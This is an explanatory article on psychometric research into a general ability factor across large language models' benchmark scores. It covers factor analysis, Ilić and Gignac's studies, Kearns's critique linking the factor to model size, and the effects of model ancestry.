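# Studies finding a general intelligence factor in large language models

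## What a general factor is and how it is found in test scores

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tends to do well on other tests if it does well on one. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a single statistical factor that accounted for about two thirds of the differences between models. Ilić had first reported such a factor in 2023. Their method comes from research on human intelligence, where psychologists have argued for more than a century about what such a factor means.

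### Spearman's school marks

The argument for a general factor began with the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and in how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He calculated the correlation between every pair of measures. A correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when boys who rank high on one tend to rank low on the other.

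| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Spearman also noticed that the correlations shrink in nearly the same order in every column, with classics at the top and music at the bottom, and he called this order a hierarchy. He concluded that the different activities all drew on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", whose nature he left for later work. Very similar subjects also shared something beyond this common function. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair.

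The sample was tiny, and the pitch figures in the table come from only the 22 boys who took music lessons. But the pattern has held up in much larger groups and with very different tests. According to Ilić and Gignac, the average correlation between tests in a wide human battery is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in scores. The strength of a general factor depends partly on how alike the tests are, so the higher average correlation of 0.61 in Spearman's table is unsurprising, given that four of the six measures are lessons at one school.

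### The one-factor model

Factor analysis explains correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Its simplest version has one factor:

score = loading × factor + error

Test scores and the factor are both standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each test has a fixed loading, which in this model equals the correlation between the test and the factor. "Error" includes luck and any skill that only that test requires. The model assumes that the errors of different tests are unrelated to one another and to the factor. Two tests can therefore correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

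If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the first and second correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the first and third at 0.63, and the second and third at 0.56. A researcher sees only these correlations and has to work backwards to the loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the first test and dividing by the one that does not gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The second and third loadings cancel out, so 0.81 is the square of the first loading, which is therefore 0.9. The same steps recover the other two loadings.

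Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for the first test, 64% for the second and 49% for the third. Studies of general factors report the average of these shares as the "variance explained", which here is (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 3, or about 65%.

Three tests are too few to check the model properly, however. They give three correlations, and the model has three loadings to adjust. Three equations in three unknowns have an exact solution whether or not a common factor produced the scores. (The exception is when the solution is impossible. Correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would require a loading above 1, but a loading is a correlation and cannot exceed 1.) With a fourth test, the model must fit six correlations with only four loadings. If the fourth test's loading is 0.6, its correlations with the other three are 0.54,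 0.48 and 0.42. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two correlations in each split gives 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, which all equal 0.3024. A single common factor requires these products to be equal, but in real data they may differ.

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts how Spearman used the differences between such products, known as tetrads, to check for a general factor across his whole table. For the four school subjects above, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, and the school was so small that chance could explain the differences. Larger batteries test the model more strictly. Twelve tests, for example, yield 66 correlations to fit with 12 loadings, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom for testing the model.

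Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that a general factor follows mathematically when all the correlations are positive, so finding one adds little once the positive manifold is known. It is more informative to ask how large the factor is and whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations.

### Choosing and checking a model

Many studies use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most total variance. Because it has no separate term for error, the component includes some of each test's error and accounts for a larger share of the variance than a factor does. In the three-test example, the first principal component accounts for 76% of the variance, against 65% for the factor. Even three uncorrelated tests would give a first component of 33%, though factor analysis would find no common factor. The gap narrows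 as tests are added. With twelve tests that all correlate at 0.45, the figures are 50% and 45%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, defines the general factor of language models as the first principal component and gives 40 to 60% as the usual human share, a little above the range in Ilić and Gignac. Percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable, especially when there are few tests.

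In exploratory factor analysis, every test may load on every factor, and the researcher sees which factors emerge from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher uses a theory to specify beforehand which tests belong to which factor, then checks whether that structure can reproduce the correlations. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) warn in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* that the labels given to exploratory factors tend to be subjective, and that factors drawn from one sample may not carry over to another.

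Exploratory factor analysis needs a rule for how many factors to keep. One such rule, parallel analysis, keeps only factors larger than those that random data of the same size would produce. It is a useful guide, but it picks the wrong number in about a quarter of cases, according to an estimate cited by Ilić and Gignac.

For confirmatory models, researchers report fit indices:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model reproduces the data than a baseline in which no tests correlate. Values of 0.95 or more usually count as good.
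- The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) makes the same comparison with a heavier deduction for complexity, and has the same usual threshold.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the remaining misfit relative to the number of ways the model could have failed, so lower is better. Schmank and colleagues asked for 0.06 or less, Ilić and Gignac for 0.08 or less.

These thresholds are conventions. A good value means the model can reproduce the observed correlations, but other models based on quite different causes may reproduce them equally well.

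A single factor seldom accounts for all the correlations among tests in a battery given to people. In an example from Kovacs and Conway, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, which means imagining how a shape looks when turned. Researchers account for such clusters with group factors, which only some of the tests share, and commonly combine these with a general factor in one of two ways. In a higher-order model, the general factor is linked to the tests only through the group factors. If verbal ability loads 0.8 on the general factor and a vocabulary test loads 0.9 on verbal ability, the test's general loading is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In a bifactor model, each test loads directly on the general factor and separately on a group factor.

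The bifactor model fitted mental test batteries better than the higher-order model in more than 90% of the comparisons in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (2017). Some of that advantage is expected, because the bifactor model has more free parameters and can therefore also fit chance patterns in the data.

### What the factor leaves open

A factor describes differences among test takers. If everyone in a group had identical scores, there would be no correlations and no factor, however able they all were. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, use chess as an example. The amount of training may explain much of the difference between players but almost nothing about how any of them chooses a move. They consider it a mistake to infer a single intelligence module in the brain from a single factor across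 people.

The result also depends on who is in the sample. Kovacs and Conway note that correlations between tests are weaker among people of high ability, so the same battery yields a weaker general factor in that group than in a group of low ability. Choosing a sample of language models requires even more care, because developers build each new model to improve on earlier ones and, as Krakauer observes, the models are not independent draws from a population.

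The second difficulty is that at least three different causal arrangements can produce the same positive manifold. The most familiar is a single common cause that raises or lowers performance on every test. Psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size, among others. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), accept that these matter a good deal for intelligence, but find that none is generally accepted as the single cause.

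Godfrey Thomson, a persistent critic of Spearman, showed from 1916 onwards that the correlations can arise without such a property. In his sampling theory, the mind contains many elementary processes, or "bonds", and each test draws on some of them. If there are 100 independent bonds of equal weight, and three tests draw at random on 81, 64 and 49 of them, the first two tests will share about 52 bonds and have an expected correlation of 0.72. The expected correlations for the other two pairs are 0.63 and 0.56. These are the same correlations as in the worked example, where the loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are the square roots of the proportions of bonds used by each test. The tetrad check cannot distinguish the two explanations either. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply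 very different accounts of how the brain works.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued against sampling theory on the grounds that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly despite their obvious overlap, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the rest intact. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues doubted whether these findings are robust.

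Tredoux also objects that bonds that can contribute to any test are general ability cut into small pieces, and that Thomson assumed the loadings when he fixed how many bonds each test uses. This is a fair reply to Thomson's claim that the laws of chance alone create the pattern. However, it does not show that the pattern has a single cause, because the bonds are still numerous and independent.

Kovacs and Conway defend a more specific version called process overlap theory. It holds that many tests with different content draw on the same few executive processes, such as keeping attention on the task, so a weakness in those processes limits performance on all of these tests. These processes rarely limit people who are strong in them, so those people's scores depend more on separate skills, which would explain why correlations between tests are weaker at high ability.

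In the third arrangement, mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier to learn, and better reasoning helps in working out new words. Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where species in a lake can flourish or decline together although no "lake factor" drives them all. Each ability grows towards a ceiling of its own, and the other abilities lift it further. At the end of growth,

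level of an ability = its own ceiling + the sum of (weight × level) over the other abilities

With two abilities, a weight of 0.25 in each direction, and ceilings that vary equally and independently from person to person, the final levels correlate at 0.47. This is about the human average, even though the calculation includes no general ability. If all the weights are equal, mutualism implies exactly the same pattern of covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

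Gignac, who later worked with Ilić on language models, objected that the human general factor is stable from age three, whereas it should strengthen through childhood if mutualism is correct. Van der Maas and Kan replied that the main premise of his critique was wrong. Correlations measured at a single time cannot distinguish between the three accounts, so other evidence is needed, such as how scores develop or how other abilities change when one improves.

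Psychologists therefore distinguish psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is the general factor treated as a summary of the correlations, and few dispute it. Psychological g would be a real property of the test taker that causes good or bad performance across the tests. Those who believe in it think test scores depend on it as thermometer readings depend on temperature. On the sampling and mutualism accounts, g is more like an economic index, which summarizes many separate developments but causes none of them.

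According to Burgoyne and colleagues (2022), explaining the positive manifold psychologically, with or without such a property, requires identifying the processes that underlie psychometric g and showing why some abilities are closer to it than others and why certain tests cluster. Psychologists have not settled whether the general factor in human scores is a real cause or a statistical summary. *More Than "Just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) proposes that human scores contain one of each. Krakauer applies the distinction to language models. A shared mechanism of inference would bring the models' general factor closer to a real cause, while overlapping training text, or later models being better at everything, would leave it closer to a statistical summary.

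## The case for a general ability: the studies of 2023 and 2024

Finding a general factor requires a population of test takers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, pointed out that machines had no natural population, since a programmer can write a program that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. They thought it was unclear whether machines had a general factor at all. A decade later, public leaderboards provided something like a population, with scores for hundreds of language models on the same benchmarks (fixed sets of questions and tasks).

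### Ilić's first study

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), Ilić analyzed the scores of 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company Hugging Face ran openly available models through the same tests under the same settings. Ilić also analyzed 88 models on 10 tests from the leaderboard of GLUE, an older collection of short language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The 2024 article by Ilić and Gignac replaced this preprint at the same web address, so a link to the 2023 study may now open the later paper, which has different figures.

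Most of the larger battery came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Ilić dropped the subtests that were too hard for most models. This is sensible, because when nearly every model is guessing, their scores differ mostly by luck and don't correlate with anything. But dropping these subtests also raises the average correlation, and it left fewer than half of MMLU's subjects in the battery. Ilić reports that 22 subtests remained, but the paper's table lists 23.

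These subtests correlated at 0.84 on average, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. The choice between principal component analysis and factor analysis hardly matters when correlations are this high, because 22 tests that all correlate at 0.84 would give 85% with the first method and 84% with the second. Every subtest loaded positively on the factor, which correlated moderately with the models' size.

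TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, had the lowest loading, 0.57, so the factor accounts for about a third of the differences in its scores. A later leaderboard analysis, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), also found that TruthfulQA differed somewhat from the other benchmarks. After allowing for the general factor, TruthfulQA scores correlated negatively with scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The paper suggests that vague common sense can conflict with factual accuracy.

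Parallel analysis pointed to two factors, but Ilić kept only one. According to *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024), only one was "statistically significant and meaningful". With 22 tests and a sample as large as 1,232 models, a minor factor can easily pass parallel analysis, even if it accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

Ilić also divided the tests into two halves and extracted a factor from each. The models' scores on the two factors correlated at 0.99, so the models ranked almost the same on both halves. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if every pair of tests correlates at 0.84, the sum of any 11 will correlate at 0.98 with the sum of the other 11, whatever causes the correlations. Both halves also consisted mostly of MMLU subjects, so the result does not show that a very different set of tests would produce the same factor.

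### Twelve tests in four categories

Ilić and Gignac started the 2024 study from a theory of human abilities. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, probably the most widely recognized one, arranges abilities in three layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle and general intelligence at the top. They assigned 12 tests to four of the broad abilities:

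- **Fluid reasoning**, or solving unfamiliar problems: HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems; and 51 quantitative reasoning questions from MMLU.
- **Quantitative knowledge**: three short sets of mathematics questions from MMLU.
- **Reading and writing**: Winogrande, in which a model chooses the word that completes an ambiguous sentence, and MMLU's high-school papers in European and US history, which require close reading of long passages.
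- **Domain-specific knowledge**: three groups of MMLU subjects, covering law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts.

Nine of the 12 scores therefore come from MMLU. The sample was 591 models, the number left after Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates.

All 66 correlations were positive, averaging 0.73 and ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The highest were between the knowledge tests. The lowest, oddly, was between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics subject, one of which Ilić and Gignac had classed as reasoning and the other as knowledge. Models averaged 33% and 31% on these sets, and guessing among four answers would give 25%, so many models probably could not do the mathematics in either.

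### Fitting a model to the scores

Ilić and Gignac expected a higher-order model to fit, with one group factor for each of the four categories. The model failed because, for two of the group factors, the estimated variance left over after the general factor was negative, and a variance cannot be negative.

Their published correlations suggest why. The table below shows the average correlations by category, and each row ends with the average among that category's own tests.

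| | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative | Reading | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | | | |
| Quantitative | 0.58 | 0.67 | | |
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.91 | |
| Knowledge | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

If the human categories suited language models, tests should correlate most strongly with others in their own category, but only the knowledge tests do. The fluid reasoning tests correlate less with one another than with the tests in any other category, largely because of HellaSwag. It correlates at 0.95 with Winogrande, a reading test, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid reasoning tests. Reading and knowledge are almost impossible to tell apart. *Improving LLM Leaderboards* warns of this difficulty in its own data. When every test loads highly on one factor, the correlations between separate factors approach 1, and the software may fail to reach a solution.

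Ilić and Gignac then ran an exploratory factor analysis. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) of 0.814 against the usual threshold of 0.95. Adding a second factor raised the TLI only to 0.870. In the two-factor model, HellaSwag had a loading of 1.07, which they took as a sign of instability. The two factors correlated at 0.78, which suggested a strong general factor behind both.

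They next tried a bifactor model with a single group factor, shared by the knowledge and reading tests. They allowed the errors of two pairs of tests to correlate, HellaSwag with Winogrande and European history with US history, because the tests in each pair were much more alike than the factors alone could explain. After inspecting the fit, they added a third pair, two of the mathematics sets.

This version reached a CFI of 0.984 and a TLI of 0.977, but its RMSEA of 0.089 exceeded the researchers' limit of 0.08. They accepted the model anyway because another measure of misfit was very low and simulations suggest that the RMSEA is too sensitive to correlated errors left out of a model.

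The general factor in this model accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. A set of algebra and statistics questions had the highest loading. Ilić and Gignac note that arithmetic is also a strong indicator of the general factor in people, and suggest that the precision and error correction needed in mathematics help language models with other tasks. Loadings on the knowledge and reading factor were positive but weaker, averaging 0.50.

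Ilić and Gignac arrived at the bifactor model by examining the data, so its good fit to the same data does not test it. The model has ten more adjustable values than the one-factor model, and some of them may capture chance features of this sample. The single group factor and the three correlated errors are therefore provisional until the same model, specified in advance, is tested on scores from new language models. Even then, a good fit would not establish what produced the scores. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* considers three explanations for the bifactor model's success with human tests: the model is correct, the fit indices are biased towards it, or the scores come from a network of abilities without any general factor.

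The positive manifold is visible in the raw correlations, so it does not depend on any of these steps. The steps also did not inflate the general factor. If twelve tests all correlated at 0.73, the general factor in a one-factor model would account for 73% of the variance, so the parts added to the model reduced that factor's share.

For the same reason, the 85% reported in 2023 and the 66% reported in 2024 are not directly comparable. Ilić's single factor included everything the tests had in common, whereas the bifactor model assigned some of it to the group factor and the correlated errors. If both were measured as first principal components, the shares would be about 85% and 75%. So roughly half of the apparent drop comes from the change of statistical model, and the rest from different tests and a different sample of language models.

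Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94, which means that the general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in the total score across all the tests. This is higher than the average variance explained because errors specific to single tests partly cancel out in a sum. Ilić and Gignac give values in the mid to high 0.80s for human test batteries.

However, their other figures imply a lower value for language models. Twelve loadings that average 0.81 add up to 9.72, so the general factor contributes the square of this, 94.5, to the variance of the total score. That variance is 12 + 2 × 66 × 0.73, or 108.4. Dividing 94.5 by 108.4 gives 0.87, about the same as in people. The published 0.94 may rest on a different weighting of the tests.

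### Why the factor looks stronger than in people

The average correlation of 0.73 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 found in humans. Ilić and Gignac explain this mainly by the models' exceptionally reliable test scores, which contain very little of the random error that weakens correlations. The median reliability of the 12 tests was 0.97, compared with 0.88 in the manual of a leading adult intelligence test and probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice.

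They offer several reasons for this. A model does not get tired or lose concentration, and it processes all text in the same way. Benchmarks can also be much longer than human tests, and the median here is 300 questions. Length cannot fully explain the result, since the shortest six tests still correlated at 0.63 on average. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) cut HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K to about 60 well-chosen questions each, and reliability for the same 591 models stayed between 0.96 and 0.99.

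The wide range of ability in the sample probably matters more. A typical model's score differed from the average by about 20 percentage points, and such large gaps are easy to measure consistently. Ilić and Gignac also removed questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which tends to raise reliability.

Their main caveat is that the battery was narrow and almost entirely verbal. It had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, and they considered its measures of fluid reasoning acceptable at best. The tests' similarity may have inflated the general factor somewhat. They note, however, that even the verbal parts of human intelligence tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, below the 0.73 they found.

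That comparison does not account for their own point about reliability. If the human verbal tests were as reliable as the benchmarks, their average correlation would rise to about 0.63 using the manual's figure for human reliability, or about 0.72 using the lower estimates. Narrow content and low measurement error together could therefore explain much, and perhaps nearly all, of the difference between models and people.

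Ilić and Gignac called for broader test batteries. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores on ten ordinary benchmarks, then introduced a battery of basic cognitive tasks.

### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may share a common efficiency in processing information and solving problems, as people may. If so, the general factor would be more than a summary of the scores. Even so, they named it artificial general ability (AGA) and avoided the term artificial general intelligence (AGI).

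Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Gignac and Szodorai reject this usage because general intelligence in psychology is a pattern of differences between test takers and can appear at any level of ability. For example, researchers have found general factors in dogs and orangutans. Gignac and Szodorai instead define AGI as the variance that AI systems' scores share across diverse tasks and more than one modality, such as verbal and spatial. A group of weak systems could meet this definition, but a battery without spatial tests could not show that any group does.

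The other reason for caution is the word "intelligence". Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the greatest capacity to reach a *novel* goal, and a valid test requires tasks the test taker has not prepared for. Achievement is what someone has attained in a field through instruction or practice. A bar examination measures achievement, because every candidate has studied law.

Practice can greatly raise a test score without raising intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai cite two students who trained themselves to repeat 68 and 82 digits from memory, when a typical adult manages about seven. Other research found that practice with digits did not help people remember letters. People who retake a well-known test of abstract reasoning improve by about two questions out of 36 each time, mainly because they become familiar with the format and refine their strategies.

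Language models learn from vast collections of text, which may include the benchmark questions or similar ones. Even developers who try to keep test material out of the training data struggle to exclude all of it. Gignac and Szodorai therefore concluded in early 2024 that AI systems had shown more evidence of achievement than of intelligence, and that "artificial general achievement" might be a better name for Ilić's factor. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects achievement or intelligence.

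A positive manifold cannot establish whether the general factor reflects ability or achievement. Measures of achievement also correlate with each other, as the school marks in Spearman's table do, and a model with more or better training data could do well in many subjects without being better at solving new problems.

To separate achievement from intelligence, researchers would need to test many models under identical conditions on tasks unlike anything in their training data. If AGA reflects intelligence in Gignac and Szodorai's sense, models that score high on it should also lead on the new tasks. If their lead largely disappears, achievement is the better explanation. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that a team led by the University of Cambridge has predicted performance on unfamiliar tasks from profiles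 of models' abilities.

Detterman's *A challenge to Watson* (2011) proposed a similar test after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Intelligence researchers would write a unique battery of tests for a computer to take. At the first level, programmers could supply data and then tailor their algorithms. At the second, they would have to fix the algorithms before supplying any data, and the computer would have to organize the information itself. Ilić and Gignac think that language models may meet the second level to some extent, since developers know they should not train models on the benchmarks. They add that models often fail to generalize what they have learned.

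Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied to Detterman with the example of a student's program from 2003. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, yet it scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests, including previously unseen tests. It succeeded because IQ tests reuse a few formats, such as finding the next number in a sequence, and the student had written rules for some of them. A useful battery therefore needs kinds of task for which nobody has prepared the models, not just new questions in a familiar format.

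Gignac and Szodorai propose adding tests of memory span and processing speed, which would be harder to dismiss as tests of achievement. They also suggest that researchers could vary the processing speed or efficiency of AI systems, which they cannot do with people, and see whether the correlations between abilities change. This would directly test whether a shared mechanism produces the general factor.

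## The case that the factor reflects model size and shared origins

Larger language models tend to do better on most tests, so the general factor might measure little more than model size, usually counted in parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Research on "scaling laws" has found that a model gets steadily better at predicting text when its developers increase its parameters, training text and computing power in the right proportions. The factor might also reflect shared origins, because many models on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals and may resemble one another for that reason.

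### How closely the factor follows parameter count

Ilić found a correlation of 0.48 between model size and the general factor in the 2023 sample, whose models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters. Size therefore accounted for about 23% of the variance in factor scores, and models of similar size could score very differently. For example, vicuna-33b-coder scored 0.96 standard deviations above the average. DataLinguistic-34B, which is about as large, scored 1.25 below it, almost the same as a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters.

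Ilić and Gignac had parameter counts for 579 of their 591 models and left out the two largest as outliers. The general factor correlated with size at 0.54, or 0.62 by rank. The rank correlation is higher because the relationship is curved. Scores on the factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, leveled off between 10 and 20 billion, and climbed slowly from 30 to 80 billion. A straight line accounts for 29% of the variance in these scores, and a curve for about 35%.

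The separate factor for knowledge and reading correlated less strongly with model size, at 0.11, or 0.42 using rank correlation. Scores on it stopped improving at 15 to 20 billion parameters. Ilić and Gignac point out that adding parameters without adding training text should bring diminishing returns, so the flattening does not show that scale stops mattering.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

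In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from the second, harder version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. When the tasks in this benchmark were selected, no language model had beaten the average human rater on any of them. They include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

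The subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average. An ordinary exploratory analysis with five factors produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all five together (the common variance). Common variance excludes error specific to each test, so this figure is not comparable with the 66% in Ilić and Gignac. The logarithm of parameter count, which treats every tenfold increase as an equal step, accounted for 47% of the variance between models on this factor (R² = 0.474).

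Kearns then built a statistical model that includes size explicitly. It starts by transforming the scores. As models grow, their scores on a test tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the guessing rate, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. A logit transformation straightens the curve:

transformed score = log[(score − guessing rate) / (1 − score)]

Kearns also lets each test have its own difficulty and steepness. On a test with four answer options, an improvement from 90% to 95% now counts nearly three times as much as one from 60% to 65%.

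Each language model has a level on five capabilities, and each capability depends partly on size:

capability = weight × log(parameter count) + remainder

The weight is the same for every language model, and the remainder allows models of equal size to differ. The capabilities then produce the scores as in ordinary factor analysis:

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

In this structured capabilities model, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale" and that it is illusory once size is included.

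### Testing the conclusion on the thesis's own numbers

The comparison behind this conclusion changes two things at once, because the structured model both transforms the scores and includes size. Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores and no size, which separates the two changes:

| Version | Shares of the largest factors | Share of each factor that size accounts for |
|---|---|---|
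| Raw scores, no size | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Transformed scores, no size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

The dominant factor split before size was added to the statistical model, so the transformation caused the split. The table also shows that the capabilities Kearns accepts follow size about as closely as the general factor Kearns rejects. If following size made a factor illusory, those capabilities would be illusory too.

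An even split does not rule out a general factor either. Kearns's factors can correlate with one another, so what all the tests share may appear in those correlations instead of in a dominant first factor. The two largest capabilities in the structured model correlate with size at roughly 0.62 and 0.74, and those correlations with size alone would make the two capabilities correlate with each other at about 0.46.

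Kearns's other evidence comes from the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), for which lower values are better. Both fall when a statistical model makes the observed scores more probable and rise with each adjustable value in the model. Adding size to the version with transformed scores cut the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743 with only five extra adjustable values. This is good evidence that size helps to predict scores, but it would help whether it affected them through a general ability or explained them without one.

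The version without size had slightly better absolute fit, with a CFI of 0.984 against 0.978 and an RMSEA of 0.062 against 0.068. Including size makes a good fit harder to achieve, because the model must also reproduce the correlation between size and each of the 19 subtasks with only five new weights. The slightly worse fit suggests that size affects some subtasks in ways the five capabilities do not capture.

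A more direct test removes the effect of size and measures the remaining correlation. Kearns predicted each score from parameter count with an S-shaped curve, subtracted the prediction, and correlated the remainders. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue, which measures the variance along the main dimension of the scores, fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total for 19 tests. Size therefore explains a fair part of the positive manifold, but the remaining correlation is as high as the average in human test batteries.

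Kearns's attempt to predict unseen subtasks points the same way. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing one. Size alone gave an average squared error of 3.56. The structured model gave 1.16, and five principal components, which Kearns computed from the other scores alone, gave 1.47. (The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.)

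For one subtask, naming shapes from drawing code, only the first of these components had much connection with the missing scores. The prediction error was still 0.47, compared with 1.28 when using model size alone. If that component were just a proxy for parameter count, it should not predict the scores much better than parameter count does.

The 2024 study did not publish correlations with size held constant, but its averages allow a back-of-envelope estimate. Suppose that every test has the average loading of 0.81 and that size is related to the tests only through the general factor. Two tests then correlate at 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.656, and each correlates with size at 0.81 × 0.54 = 0.437. The standard formula for a correlation with a third variable held constant gives

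(0.656 − 0.437²) / (1 − 0.437²) ≈ 0.57

So parameter count would account for only a small part of the correlation in that sample as well.

### Training data and compute

Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale. A developer can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more text will usually be better. The computing power used in training, or compute, reflects both model size and the amount of text.

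*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analyzed 809 models released from 2022 to 2025. It attributes 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to greater training compute. Across models in general, differences between companies accounted for 14–18% of the performance differences. The frontier result concerns the best scores on one benchmark, so it does not show how much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from compute. But it makes it likely that a fuller measure of scale would correlate more strongly with the general factor than parameter count does.

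*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It tested whether 41 models could track a character's false beliefs. Parameter count predicted their accuracy, but the amount of training text did not add a statistically significant improvement to the prediction. The study covers too few models and tasks to tell us much about the general factor.

By the same rough calculation, if a measure of scale correlated at 0.9 with the general factor, two typical tests would still correlate at about 0.27 after controlling for that measure. Only a measure that correlated almost perfectly with the factor would bring the correlation between the tests close to zero.

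### Families of models

Most developers who submitted models to the leaderboard built them from existing models instead of training them from scratch. They usually fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new material) or merged several by combining their parameters. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, traced the ancestry of 2,934 models on the second leaderboard and found that about 60% were fine-tunes or merges.

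When Tamura and colleagues predicted a model's answers by averaging those of its closest relatives, the predictions correlated with actual performance at 0.52. The correlation was only 0.26 for a neural network that used architecture, parameter count and whether the model was a fine-tune or a merge. Ancestry and these features overlap, however, because a fine-tuned model normally has the same number of parameters as its parent.

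Ilić and Gignac expected the objection that many of their models were too alike. They began with 3,862 models and used a clustering program to remove near-copies, which left 2,680. Three months later, 264 had disappeared from the site, and another was a duplicate whose name differed only in capital letters. They drew two smaller samples from the remaining 2,415. For the first, they kept the 1,599 models they judged to be distinct based on names and parameter counts. For the second, they treated two models as too similar if they had the same parameter count and 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other. This left the 591 models in their main analysis. The results were very similar in all three samples.

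This is more reassuring about near-copies than about shared ancestry, because a model's name is a poor guide to its ancestry. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can rename it entirely. The rule would also treat two unrelated models as duplicates if they had equal parameter counts and names of up to 20 characters, since 20 edits can turn any such name into any other. Tamura and colleagues instead used the parent models that developers had listed in each model's documentation, and the files that record merges. Ilić and Gignac's sample could include up to 591 distinct names but far fewer independent families.

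Copies of a model do not create correlations by themselves. If a researcher entered every model in a dataset ten times, the correlations would stay the same and only the apparent sample size would grow. Model families affect the correlations because some families are much stronger than others.

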